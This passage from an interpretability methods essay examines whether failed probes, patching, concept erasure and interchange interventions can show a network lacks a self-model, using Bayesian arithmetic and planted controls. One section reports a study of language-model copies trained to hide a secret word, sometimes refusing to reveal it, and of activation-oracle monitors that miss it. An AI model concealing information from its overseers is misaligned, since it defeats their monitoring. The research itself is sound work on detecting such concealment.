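Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that readability and steering usually go together. Across 24 sets of questions with two possible answers each, the lens's accuracy at its best layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The two studies are compatible because their steering vectors carried different content. Billa's vector was the average activation for prompts with one answer minus the average for prompts with other answers, so it carried an answer rather than a task.

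Billa also shows that steering can miss information. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, an MLP recovered more than 70% of the answers in each of five groups of questions, while the lens recovered none. Steering had no effect on these questions at the middle layers, though it worked at later ones. A team that steered only at the middle layers could have concluded that the information was absent. Billa adds that no steering method can work at a layer where the MLP fails. That claim seems too strong, since a vector like Nadaf's can start a computation whose result appears only in later layers.

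### Activation patching with matched inputs

Many causal tests start from a successful probe and change the activations along the direction it found. A failed probe provides no such direction, so researchers have to intervene on whole components or search for a direction by its effect on the output.

Activation patching works on whole components. Suppose that two conversations are identical except for one line, which tells a language model that it is playing White in one and Black in the other. Both then ask for its next move. The test has four steps:

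1. Check that the model's replies differ in the way the changed line requires.
2. Run the model on the White conversation and record its activations.
3. Run it on the Black conversation, but replace the activations at one site, such as one token at one layer, with the recorded ones.
4. Measure how far the reply moves towards the reply for White.

If $M$ is the log odds of a White move against a Black one, the share of the difference that the patch transfers is

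$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{Black}}}{M_{\text{White}} - M_{\text{Black}}}.$$

A value near 1 means that the site carries most of what makes the replies differ. Barez and colleagues point out that the measure becomes unreliable when the two replies hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

If researchers patch every token at one layer, $R$ must equal 1, because later layers receive no other input. So when the replies differ, patching enough of the network will always have an effect. A value of zero at one site shows only that this site does not carry the difference by itself. When the replies do not differ, patching is uninformative because there is no difference to transfer. The evidence for absence then comes from the first step, if the model replies in the same way to inputs where a self-model should have made the replies differ.

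A successful patch does not prove that the model has a self-model, because in the early layers it may only carry the word "White" from the changed line. Researchers should check whether the same patch also changes answers to other questions that depend on which side the model is playing, and leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure removes a property from the activations and tests whether the network still works without it. The simplest version starts from a linear probe with direction $w$ and removes the part of the activations that lies along it:

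$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

After researchers remove a probe's direction from the activations, other directions may still reveal the property, so they train a new probe on the result, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. In amnesic probing, they then measure how much worse the network does at its task. A newer method, LEACE, needs no repetition. It changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every value of the property, which guarantees that no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

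These methods remove only what a given class of probes can find, so they are nearly useless after a failed linear probe. If the best possible linear probe is no better than a constant guess, the class averages of the activations must already be equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the network performs exactly as before. In the exclusive-or example from Othello, LEACE would "erase" disc colour without changing the activations, and the network would go on using the board. Reporting this as additional, causal evidence of absence would count the failed probe twice.

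Erasing a property so that no probe, however strong, could recover it would require removing everything from which it could be computed. If the input determines the property, this could include much of the input itself, and removing that would change the network's output whether or not the network had a self-model.

Even when a probe succeeds, erasure can give the wrong answer. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that when a concept is correlated with the network's main task, a probe for that concept can use main-task features even if the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the extra features help separate the hardest examples by a wider margin.

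A small example shows the damage. Suppose that the activations are two numbers, $m$ for the main task and $p$ for the concept, and that the network answers "yes" whenever $m$ is positive. It ignores $p$. Because the two are correlated, the probe for the concept learns the slanted direction $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Removing that direction gives

$$(m, p) \;\to\; \left(\frac{m - p}{2},\; \frac{p - m}{2}\right).$$

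An example with $m = 1$ and $p = 3$ now has $-1$ in the first position, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The network now uses a concept that it did not use before the erasure.

Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in trained classifiers. They trained one to judge whether one sentence contradicted another without relying on negation words such as "never". Repeatedly erasing negation should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for erasure. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier relied on negation.

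Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words, and the concept to be erased was sentence length. The classifier did not use length before the erasure, but by the time its accuracy began to fall, changing the length could shift its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. In other tests, adversarial removal, which trains a network against a probe so that the probe can no longer find the concept, often left much of the concept in place.

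So erasure can wrongly suggest that a network uses a concept, and it can fail to remove a concept that the network does use. LEACE does not avoid the first error, because it also removes correlated features whose averages differ with the concept. For self-models, an eraser trained on ordinary conversations to remove authorship might also remove everything about the assistant's role. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing a removal method on a classifier that does not use the concept. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the damage with the damage from removing random components of the same size.

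### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions test a precise hypothesis about what a variable does. They belong to a framework called causal abstraction, in which researchers write down a simple algorithm and test whether the network responds to changes as the algorithm would.

One possible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the ones, sets a "carry" variable to 1 if their sum is above 9, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 has none. If researchers run the algorithm on the first sum but take the carry from the second, it gives 81. They then run the network on the first sum, replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from the second, and check whether the network also outputs 81. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

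Swapping activations to test a hypothesized algorithm is more specific than ordinary patching, because the algorithm predicts the exact output. It also doesn't need a successful probe. In distributed alignment search, researchers train a rotation of the activations so that swapping a few rotated coordinates between inputs has the effect the algorithm predicts, then test the rotation on new pairs of inputs. If no rotation works, that is evidence that no small set of directions at that site plays the role of the algorithm's variable, provided that training found the best rotation.

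A rotation can find only linear codes, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that allowing more flexible maps makes the test trivial. Suppose no two inputs share the same activations, the network can do the task, and a few technical conditions hold. Then, for any algorithm that does the task, some map makes the network match it. Roughly, such a map can recognise both inputs used in an intervention from their activations, look up the algorithm's answer, and supply activations that lead to that answer.

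Their experiments suggest such maps are easy to learn. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". A nonlinear map achieved 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a small random network with a different task, the most flexible map scored over 80%. A test that succeeds on random networks cannot show that a self-model is present, and it will rarely give a negative result.

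The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, although the maps for random language models did work on held-out sentences. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to older philosophical arguments that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. The theorem holds even when the system must have the right causal relations, a requirement that some philosophers had hoped would block those arguments. In practice, researchers have mostly used linear maps.

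Linear maps can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose that one direction, $d$, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Another, $s$, is always zero in normal use but would change the output if it were not. The target input has $(d, s) = (-1, 0)$ and the source has $(1, 0)$. If researchers patch only the part of the activations along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, the result is

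$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The patch has turned on $s$, so the output changes as if the network had been using $d$. Makelov and colleagues do not think this rules out patching parts of the activations, but they call for more evidence that the network really uses the patched part.

The newest paper on this, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), recounts a reply by Wu and colleagues that a real feature may overlap with dormant directions, meaning ones that later layers ignore. A patch that involves a dormant direction is therefore not automatically an illusion. But the paper also shows that the problem can arise without any dormant direction. If the examples are far enough apart, a linear map can connect a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated one that steers the output.

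To demonstrate this, they trained a map on the language model Pythia 1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The intervention worked, even though English has no such rule and nobody would expect the model to follow one. A pure rotation was much less effective, even though the successful map was only slightly more flexible. The same kind of map also found a "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model probably did not need them.

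Claims of absence face the same trade-off here as with probes. A flexible map will find a self-model in almost any network, while a failed search with a rotation is evidence only against a linearly encoded self-model. Researchers can make the result more informative by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network, testing it on new kinds of input, and removing any directions the search finds.

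### How causal tests miss what a network uses

The last of these checks can fail because networks often hold copies of the same information in different components, so removing one may change nothing. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that models can compensate for removed parts, so its result on addition is not conclusive. Barez and colleagues say that identified circuits typically explain only 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that components outside them may still matter.

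Removing a component and inserting it can give different answers, depending on how the copies combine:

| How the network combines two copies | Remove one copy | Insert one copy where both are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | Output stays the same | Output changes |
| It needs both copies | Output changes | Output stays the same |

A team that only removes components would miss the first arrangement, and one that only inserts them would miss the second. Single tests of either kind become less reliable as the number of copies grows. A network with 360 attention heads has 64,620 pairs of heads, and testing every pair would still miss a third copy. Patching a whole layer first and then narrowing the search is often easier.

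An intervention can also miss the right layer, as in Billa's steering experiments, or the right site. In Leela, for example, patching only the starting squares of moves would have missed the site. Averaging over many inputs may hide the effect of a component that matters on only a few, so researchers should also report how often the intervention noticeably changes the output.

The most serious problem with causal tests for a self-model, as with probes, is that the test inputs may never require one. If researchers patched or erased a language model's self-model while it answered trivia questions, its answers might stay the same. Researchers need a task on which a system with a self-model behaves differently from one without it.

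### A protocol for a small grid world

Suppose a team builds such a task in a 9 × 9 grid world with a red body, a blue body and a goal in the centre. At the start of each episode, the program randomly gives the agent control of one body. The other body moves at random. At every step, the agent receives the board and its own previous output as input, and it earns a reward when the body it controls reaches the goal. The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries information from one step to the next.

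No single view of the board shows which body belongs to the agent. It has to compare its outputs with what happens. Away from the walls, its own body always makes the move that it chose, while the other makes the same move a quarter of the time. The chance that both bodies have matched the first $n$ outputs is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^n,$$

which is 25% after one step and less than 2% after three. The label "red is mine" therefore varies between episodes and depends on the effects of the agent's own outputs. A network that represents it has a self-model in a modest sense.

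One causal test switches which body the agent controls and checks whether its behaviour adapts. Researchers place a red body to the left of the goal and a blue body to the right, so red must go right and blue must go left. An agent that does not know which body it controls will choose correctly half the time. Partway through an episode, the program switches the agent's outputs from red to blue without any visible sign. If the agent soon starts choosing the correct moves for blue, it must be using information about which body it controls, even if every probe has failed.

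If the agent keeps playing for red after the switch, that alone does not show that it lacks a self-model. An agent that never met a switch in training might identify its body in the first few steps and never check again. The team should also test it in new episodes, where it moves red in some and blue in others. For comparison, the team could train one agent without memory, which cannot identify the body it moves, and another that always moves red. The always-red agent should do well until the switch and then keep playing for red, because its training never required it to identify its body.

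To trace what carries the change, the team needs two matched histories that look the same on the board but differ in their recorded outputs. The outputs match red's movements in the first history and blue's in the second. If both bodies make the same last move before the decision, the latest view of the board and the latest output are also the same in both histories. The agent can then work out which body it moves only from its memory of earlier outputs. A working agent should go to the right after the first history and to the left after the second. Since the agent did not choose all of these outputs, the team should first check that it still plays sensibly after such histories.

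Swapping the agent's whole memory between the two histories must also swap its next moves. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code. Once the full swap works, the team can swap smaller parts of the memory, or train a rotation to find the directions that matter. Perhaps no small part will be enough to swap the moves. For example, the agent might store its recent outputs and the movements of both bodies, and work out at each step which body is its own. It would then adapt to the switch without keeping the answer in memory, so a probe for a stored answer could fail.

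**Separate "which body" from "which move".** A successful swap might only have carried a planned move. To find out, the team takes memory from an episode in which the agent moves blue and needs to go up. It inserts the relevant part into an episode in which the agent moves red, with red still to the left of the goal and blue to the right. The next output shows what that part carries:

| Next output | What the inserted part probably carries |
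|---|---|
| Left | The agent moves blue |
| Up | A planned move |
| Right | Nothing that the agent uses here |
| Down | Unclear, since the swap may have disrupted the memory |

The team removes the part it has found by replacing that part's activity with its average over many episodes. If the agent relies on the part, it should choose correctly between red and blue only 50% of the time, but it should still reach the goal when there is only one body on the board. Replacing random parts of the same size should do much less damage. If the agent still chooses correctly after the first removal, the team should repeat the exchange with that part removed to see whether another part has taken over.

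The memoryless agent should show the pattern expected if this self-model is absent. It should choose correctly half the time, respond the same way to both histories, and contain nothing a probe can decode beyond the current board and the previous output. The agent trained with random bodies should differ on all of these tests except perhaps the probe. If the protocol can tell these two agents apart, finding the memoryless agent's pattern in a third agent is evidence that the third agent does not track which body it moves in this world. Otherwise, a negative result on the third agent is uninformative.

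## How much does a negative result lower the probability of a self-model?

The strength of a negative result from a probe or the grid-world protocol depends mostly on how often the method would miss a self-model that was there. Doctors can use Bayes' rule to interpret a negative test for a disease, and the same rule applies to probes. It implies that one negative result often lowers the probability of a self-model less than people expect, and that more probes of a similar kind soon stop lowering it.

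### The failed probe as a diagnostic test

Suppose that a team decides in advance what counts as a positive result, such as beating the best baseline by five percentage points on new inputs. The sensitivity of the test, $s$, is the probability of a positive result on a network that has a self-model. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the probability of a positive result on a network that has none, which could happen if the probe has learned a nuisance feature. If the team starts by giving the self-model a probability of $p$, the probability after a negative result is

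$$P(\text{self-model} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the network has a self-model and the probe misses it. The denominator adds the probability that the network has none and the probe correctly finds nothing. With a starting probability of 50%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, this gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%.$$

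If the sensitivity is only 30%, about 42% remains, so the team has learned very little. The starting probability matters just as much:

| Sensitivity | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 42% | 87% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |

The team has to estimate the starting probability from what it knows about the network's training and tasks, not from the probe. The estimate also depends on what "self-model" means. Before anyone trained a probe, it was improbable that the Othello network represented its own competence, but such a representation is much more probable in a chat assistant. Two people who agree about the probe could still disagree about whether the assistant has a self-model if they started with different probabilities.

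The false-positive rate has less effect on the probability that remains after a negative result. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% in the worked example increases that probability only from 17% to 20%. A team that wants to show absence should therefore accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30%, a negative result would leave a probability of about 7%, but the test would wrongly flag 30% of the networks that have no self-model.

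### Probes that share a blind spot

Running more probes can make up for low sensitivity if the probes miss different self-models. Suppose each probe has a sensitivity of 80% and, for simplicity, no false positives. If their misses are independent, the chance that $n$ probes all miss a self-model is $0.2^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows.

Now suppose that one in ten possible self-models has a form that none of the probes can read. To reach 80% overall, each probe must find eight ninths of the others. The chance that all $n$ miss is then

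$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^n,$$

which never falls below 10%. Starting from 50%, the remaining probabilities are:

| Number of failed probes | If misses are independent | If one in ten self-models is unreadable by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 9.1% |

After one probe fails to find a self-model, unreadable self-models account for half of the remaining probability that the network has one. After three failures, they account for almost 99% of it, so a fourth probe of the same kind would barely lower the probability further. To lower the probability of a self-model from 50% to 1%, the team would have to be confident that probes of this kind are all unable to read at most about one self-model in a hundred.

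Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello shared a blind spot of this kind. Changing the label or using an MLP probe removed it, but probing every layer did not. Causal tests can also help because they often fail for different reasons than probes do, but both can miss a self-model if the test inputs never require the network to use it.

In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) defends a more favourable view of failed probes. Yetman calls the failure of one probe "poor evidence" that information is absent, but the failure of all attempted probes "strong (though defeasible) evidence". Yetman supports the first claim with the analogy of a scavenger hunt, where a child's failure to follow the clues doesn't show that an adult can't follow them. The same analogy raises a doubt about the second claim, because if nineteen more children failed, we would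 not learn much more about the adult.

Suppose a negative result is strong evidence against a self-model only if it is at least ten times as likely without a self-model as with one. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the whole set of probes may then miss at most 9.5% of self-models. Whether the set meets this standard depends on which probes the team tried, and "all attempted probes" could mean two linear probes at one layer. Yetman recommends using many different probes from several families, which makes a low enough miss rate more plausible, but a team would still have to measure it.

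Yetman also takes the failure of all probes as evidence that the activations carry no information about the property. This inference is too strong when the input determines the property.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted self-models

The obvious way to measure sensitivity is to search networks known to have a self-model. For example, one group of researchers could train 60 networks, planting a self-model in half of them by design or through training. A second group would then search all 60 without knowing which half is which. If the searchers knew, they could keep changing layers and settings until they found the planted self-models, but they wouldn't have that knowledge to guide them in a new network.

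Suppose the searchers find all 30. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate $m$ is the value at which 30 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad m \approx 9.5\%.$$

This just meets the standard for "strong" evidence above. If the team cautiously uses the upper bound of 9.5% as the miss rate, a negative result on a new network lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. One miss among the 30 would raise the bound to about 15%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 successes with no misses. The team must also train each network separately, because testing 30 copies of one network would be little better than testing it once.

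The bound applies only to self-models like the planted ones. Suppose that 70% of the self-models that could plausibly arise resemble them and that the search misses all the others. The overall miss rate could then be

$$0.7 \times 9.5\% + 30\% \approx 37\%,$$

and a negative result would leave about 28% instead of 9%. To make this less likely, the builders could plant self-models in the forms that are hard to read, such as an exclusive-or of two features, a code split between tokens, or a representation that appears only on a few inputs. The searchers should not know which forms to expect.

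The planted self-models should also vary in strength. In the grid world, for example, the builders could vary the share of training episodes in which the agent has to identify which body it moves, from 100% to 1%. They could measure the strength of each resulting self-model by how often the agent chooses correctly between red and blue. The team could then estimate the search's sensitivity at each strength and report the weakest self-model that the search would usually detect.

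Other fields already plant signals for this purpose. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a tool that looks for features of DNA sequences associated with a biological outcome. One control runs the tool on simulated outcomes that depend on five chosen features, which it should rank at the top. Finding nothing in the real data is informative only if the tool "recovers a planted effect of comparable size". Another control runs the tool on shuffled labels, where it should find nothing.

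*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method for finding kinds of input on which language models make more errors. The researchers planted one such group in simulated data, giving it a higher error rate than the 40% they set elsewhere. In two of their settings, the difference had to reach 36 to 37 percentage points before the method confirmed the planted pattern about 80% of the time. In another setting, it had to reach 46 to 47 points. A negative result from this method would therefore not rule out a group of inputs on which the model fails 60% of the time instead of 40%.

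### An agent with a built-in self-model

Phua (2025), *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, describes small networks that act in a grid world and could serve as positive controls. Phua stresses that these agents are not conscious. Each has a module called the self-model, which receives 89 numbers from inside the agent but not the view of the grid. The numbers consist of the agent's memory, the contents of a shared workspace, the scores of its possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. Phua trained the agents to use this module to predict whether their next decision would be correct, so it is a self-model in the sense that it represents the agent's own competence.

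In the main experiment, an agent saw one of two cues, partly hidden by noise, and later had to report which it was and give a confidence level, which worked as a bet on its answer. Phua then replaced the module's output with zeros, without retraining, in agents trained from 20 different random starts. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 88.5% to 88.2%. Before the change, the agents' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Afterward the score was 0.50 in every agent, because confidence stayed nearly the same whatever the agent had seen.

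The agent's wiring largely guaranteed this result, because the part that reports confidence reads only from the module, while the part that chooses actions could bypass it in this experiment. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about how self-models arise or work in other networks. But the agent is useful as a positive control. Researchers know where the self-model is, what it represents and which behaviour should suffer when they remove it, so they can check whether a search finds it.

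Such a control would probably be too easy, because the module sits in one known place and its 64 outputs vary along only about two independent dimensions. A self-model that arose in training without being built in could be spread across the network and mixed with other content. If a probe found the module in all 20 agents, the upper bound on the probe's miss rate would be about 14%, but only for self-models as compact as this one.

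An agent can also have the module without having a working self-model. In one of Phua's agents, confidence was no better than chance because the workspace held no information about whether the answer would be correct. When Phua switched off the workspace in the other agents but left the module intact, their confidence fell to chance too. If the builders classed such agents as positive controls, they would count a correct negative result as a miss, so they should check each agent's behaviour before giving it to the searchers.

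The agents with the module switched off are not clean negative controls either. The information that the module read is still present elsewhere in the agent. Phua found that the module predicted correctness only about five points better than a standard compression method of about the same size. A probe trained to predict correctness might therefore succeed on an agent that no longer uses this information. Agents trained from the start without the module or the confidence task would be a better comparison, though even their activations may reveal how clear the cue was.

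### Activation oracles that missed a hidden word

Positive controls can also reveal that a method fails on the network it was built to study. This happened with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. They are attractive for self-model searches because a researcher can ask what a network represents without first choosing a label and training a probe for it.

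Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and gave clues without ever saying it. They then trained a separate activation oracle on each copy's activations, expecting that it might become a specialist at reading that copy, and another on the original model, which had no secret word. They asked every oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

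The specialists did worst on their own subject. For copies trained only on the game, and trained to give helpful clues, the results were:

| The activation oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| On the original model | 94% | 99% |
| On copies with a different hidden word | 71% | 86% |
| On copies with the same hidden word | 35% | 51% |

For example, when "leaf" was the correct answer, the activation oracle for "leaf" gave it a lower probability than it gave most of the other words when they were correct. In copies that hid both "leaf" and "moon", it missed "leaf" but gave "moon" a much higher probability. All the activation oracles did worse on copies trained to refuse to reveal their word, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

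Linear probes, in contrast, identified the hidden word from the copies' activations more than 98% of the time. But Bersia and Gaintseva warn that activations from the same 20 trained copies appeared in both training and test data. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise the checkpoint, which also determines the word. That might explain why the probes did well even when a copy was answering an unrelated arithmetic question. They also trained probes on some versions of the copies and tested them on others. They report that the trace of the word carried over, but do not claim that the probes read the word independently of the checkpoint.

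The misses do not depend on the probes, however. The activation oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time, even though it had never received activations from the altered copies and so could not have learned to recognise them. The information was therefore in the activations, and the specialists failed to report it. They seemed to have read it, since probes on their own activations picked the right word out of five more than 90% of the time when the copies were giving clues. Undoing part of the specialists' training in layers 18 to 23 also made the right word more probable again. The study covers one base model and five words, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

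An auditor could easily overestimate the sensitivity of such a tool. Suppose she tests the "leaf" specialist on copies with other hidden words, and it identifies the right word 71% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 5%, she would conclude that a negative result lowers the probability of a hidden word from 50% to 23%. But if the copy's word is "leaf" and the sensitivity is 35%, a negative result lowers the probability only to about 41%.

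The same problem could affect tests for self-models. A specialist missed the word that was present throughout its training. If a network represented itself in the same way on every input, an activation oracle trained on that network might learn to leave the self-model out of its answers. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this, but the possibility suggests that researchers should include activation oracles trained on other networks, where the architecture allows it.

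### Null results in decoding the brain

Neuroscientists have had to interpret failed decoders for much longer. They train classifiers, usually linear ones, on brain activity to tell what a person or animal is seeing or remembering. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that successful decoding is a poor guide to what the brain represents, because the classifier may use information that the brain does not. They are just as sceptical of failed decoding, which they call "a thin basis" for claims about what a brain region does not represent. The researcher may have chosen the wrong classifier or stimuli, or the brain may use a code that a linear classifier cannot easily read.

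*Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System* (Dubois and colleagues, 2015) compared functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) with recordings from single neurons in macaques. Decoders could read the direction a face was pointing from the fMRI data in every face-sensitive patch studied. They could not read whose face it was, although neurons in the front patches represented identity very strongly. Each point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of many neurons, and the neurons that responded to similar identities were not close enough together for the combined signal to show differences between identities.

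This is a measured false negative, and it shows how a positive control can mislead. The same method had decoded the direction of the face from the same scans, so a researcher might have trusted it to decode identity too. AI researchers can record every activation, so they have this problem only if they introduce it themselves, for example by averaging activations over all the tokens in a passage, which could cancel out a self-model that appears at only a few of them.

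*Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use* lists three reasons a classifier might do no better than chance at telling two conditions apart. The brain region may not be involved in either condition, it may respond differently to them in a way the classifier cannot detect, or it may be equally active in both. The last explanation would also apply to a network that used its self-model equally for questions about itself and questions about the weather.

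A failed decoder can also mislead a line of research. In 2017, Wolff and colleagues asked people to remember two items and recorded the electrical activity at their scalps. They could decode the item a person was attending to, but not the one the person would need later. A brief flash on the screen made the unattended item decodable. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain had stored it in the connections between neurons, with no ongoing activity.

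In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalysed the data and found that the memory had not been silent. They could decode it reliably from the strength of alpha waves, a slow rhythm in the same recordings. The original measure, raw voltage, also worked in the sessions with the clearest signals. They attribute the first negative result to weak statistical power. The same analyses could not decode memories that people no longer needed, which makes it less likely that the new method found a signal everywhere. Researchers still disagree about what the flash does. According to Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, it may disturb the networks that hold the memory or make an existing signal easier to detect.

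Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report a more careful null result in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They published their predictions and criteria in advance, then used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people as they viewed images. One of the theories predicts that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds the contents of conscious experience. In recordings from electrodes inside the skull, decoders could use activity at the back of the brain, but not in the prefrontal cortex, to identify whether a face pointed left, right or forward.

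Ferrante and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, rather than treating the lack of a significant result as proof of absence. The electrode data were 5.1 to 8.7 times as likely if direction could not be decoded from prefrontal activity as if it could. The fMRI data were less clear, supporting absence at 34% to 55% of points in the prefrontal cortex and presence at 1% to 9%, with the rest inconclusive.

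They also had a kind of positive control for another prediction, that prefrontal activity should rise both when an image appears and when it disappears. The main analysis found this pattern at none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes but at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The method could therefore detect the pattern, though we can't tell from ten detections how many cases it missed. A later exploratory analysis that allowed for different timing found a similar pattern at one prefrontal electrode, but earlier than the theory had predicted.

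Bayes factors of 5.1 and 8.7 lower a prior probability of 50% to about 16% and 10%. These are the probabilities that a decoder of this kind could read a face's direction from the recorded activity. The probability that the prefrontal cortex represents the direction could be higher, because the Bayes factors account for noise in the decoder's scores but not for codes that the decoder cannot read.

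## How well do published findings of missing self-representation hold up?

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) makes one of the most explicit claims that a network lacks a self-representation. Ye trained a very small network to predict a signal that the network's own actions partly controlled. Ye concluded that the network could account for those actions in its predictions without representing that it had acted, and wrote that six experiments confirm "a genuine representational absence". The experiments support the much narrower conclusion that a linear probe could not easily read one variable, which the network had little need to store.

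### A network that keeps no record of its actions

Ye's network is a GRU, a type of recurrent network, with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Its state consists of 192 numbers, which are running averages of the GRU's output $g$:

$$h(t) = (1-\alpha)\,h(t-1) + \alpha\, g(t)$$

A quarter of the numbers use $\alpha = 0.02$, which makes them averages over a long period. Another quarter use $\alpha = 0.80$ and mostly reflect the latest output, and the rest fall in between. The network receives a signal with four channels, each the sum of two sine waves and noise, and predicts the next value of every channel. An action $a(t)$ adds $2a(t)$ to the first channel only.

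In the main test, the actions came in bursts. Ye labelled each step "active" during a burst, "trailing" for the 50 steps after it, and "quiet" otherwise. In the later part of training, an extra loss pushed the network to encode these labels in its state. A separate linear probe then tried to read them and recognised only 12.3% of the trailing steps. The six experiments appear to be this one and five attempts to improve on it:

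| Experiment | Result | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the state | 12.3% of trailing steps | No easily readable linear code |
| Actions 1.5 times as strong | 1.9 points higher | The strength of the action was not the main problem |
| Actions twice as strong | Marginal gain | The same |
| Slow running average as a readout | At most 34% | The network's output may hold more than the first probe found |
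| A second GRU as the probe | 1.4% | The probe's training failed |
| Predicting text in which "i" is rare | No "i" predicted correctly | Rare words gave the network too little practice |

Only the GRU probe addresses the possibility that a linear probe was too weak. Ye takes the GRU probe's failure as proof that the state held nothing to extract, but also reports that the probe had collapsed to the most common answer. A GRU can in principle do anything a linear probe can, so a score far below the linear probe's suggests that it was trained badly. Giving more weight to the rare class during training might have helped, and a control task would have shown whether the probe could learn anything from these activations.

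The running average casts some doubt on the claim of absence, because it used only what the GRU itself produced and still raised recall from 12.3% to as much as 34%. But recall alone is hard to interpret. A probe that ignored the activations and answered "trailing" at random 34% of the time would also correctly label 34% of the trailing steps. Without the false alarm rate, we can't tell whether either score is better than guessing.

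The linear probe read all 192 numbers at once, so it could have detected a linear code even if the code was spread across them, but it may have missed a code for the size of recent actions. If the actions were positive as often as negative, their effects would largely cancel in a running average, and the average after a burst would look much like the average after a quiet period. A nonlinear probe might still find a difference, as might one that combined the states from several steps. Of the six experiments, only the GRU probe could have checked this, and it did not train properly.

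### Does the added channel serve as a positive control?

Ye then gave the network one more input, a running record of how strongly it had acted:

$$\tau(t) = 0.95\,\tau(t-1) + 0.05\,|a(t)|$$

Recall rose to 56.5%. Ye argues that the extra loss, the target and the amount of training were the same as before, so none of them can explain the earlier failure. This is a reasonable positive control. It shows that the labels and the linear probe can work, and it makes a simple programming error less likely.

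But the new channel almost contains the answer. Because it averages the absolute size of the actions, positive and negative ones no longer cancel. When a burst ends, the average shrinks by 5% per step and still holds about 8% of its value 50 steps later, and those 50 steps are the period the probe has to recognise. Even with this help, the probe missed more than four in ten trailing steps. Finding a variable that researchers put into the input is weak evidence that the method would find one the network had computed itself. A single success in a single network also shows, with 95% confidence, only that the method misses no more than 95% of such representations.

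Ye's later experiments also suggest that the scores are unstable. With the channel in place, recall ranged from 21.5% to 66.3%, depending on how and when the network learned to choose its actions. Ye reports only one random seed for each of these figures, so we don't know how much of the difference between 12.3% and 56.5% would remain if the experiments were repeated.

### Whose actions were they?

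A more basic problem is that the network did not choose the actions that the label describes. In the main test, the program chose them at random, and the network received only the four channels, with no copy of the action. It therefore could not distinguish "I acted recently" from "something disturbed the first channel recently". A probe for this label tests memory for disturbances, so even a perfect score would not have revealed a self-model. The grid-world agent, by contrast, has to recognise the effects of outputs it chose itself.

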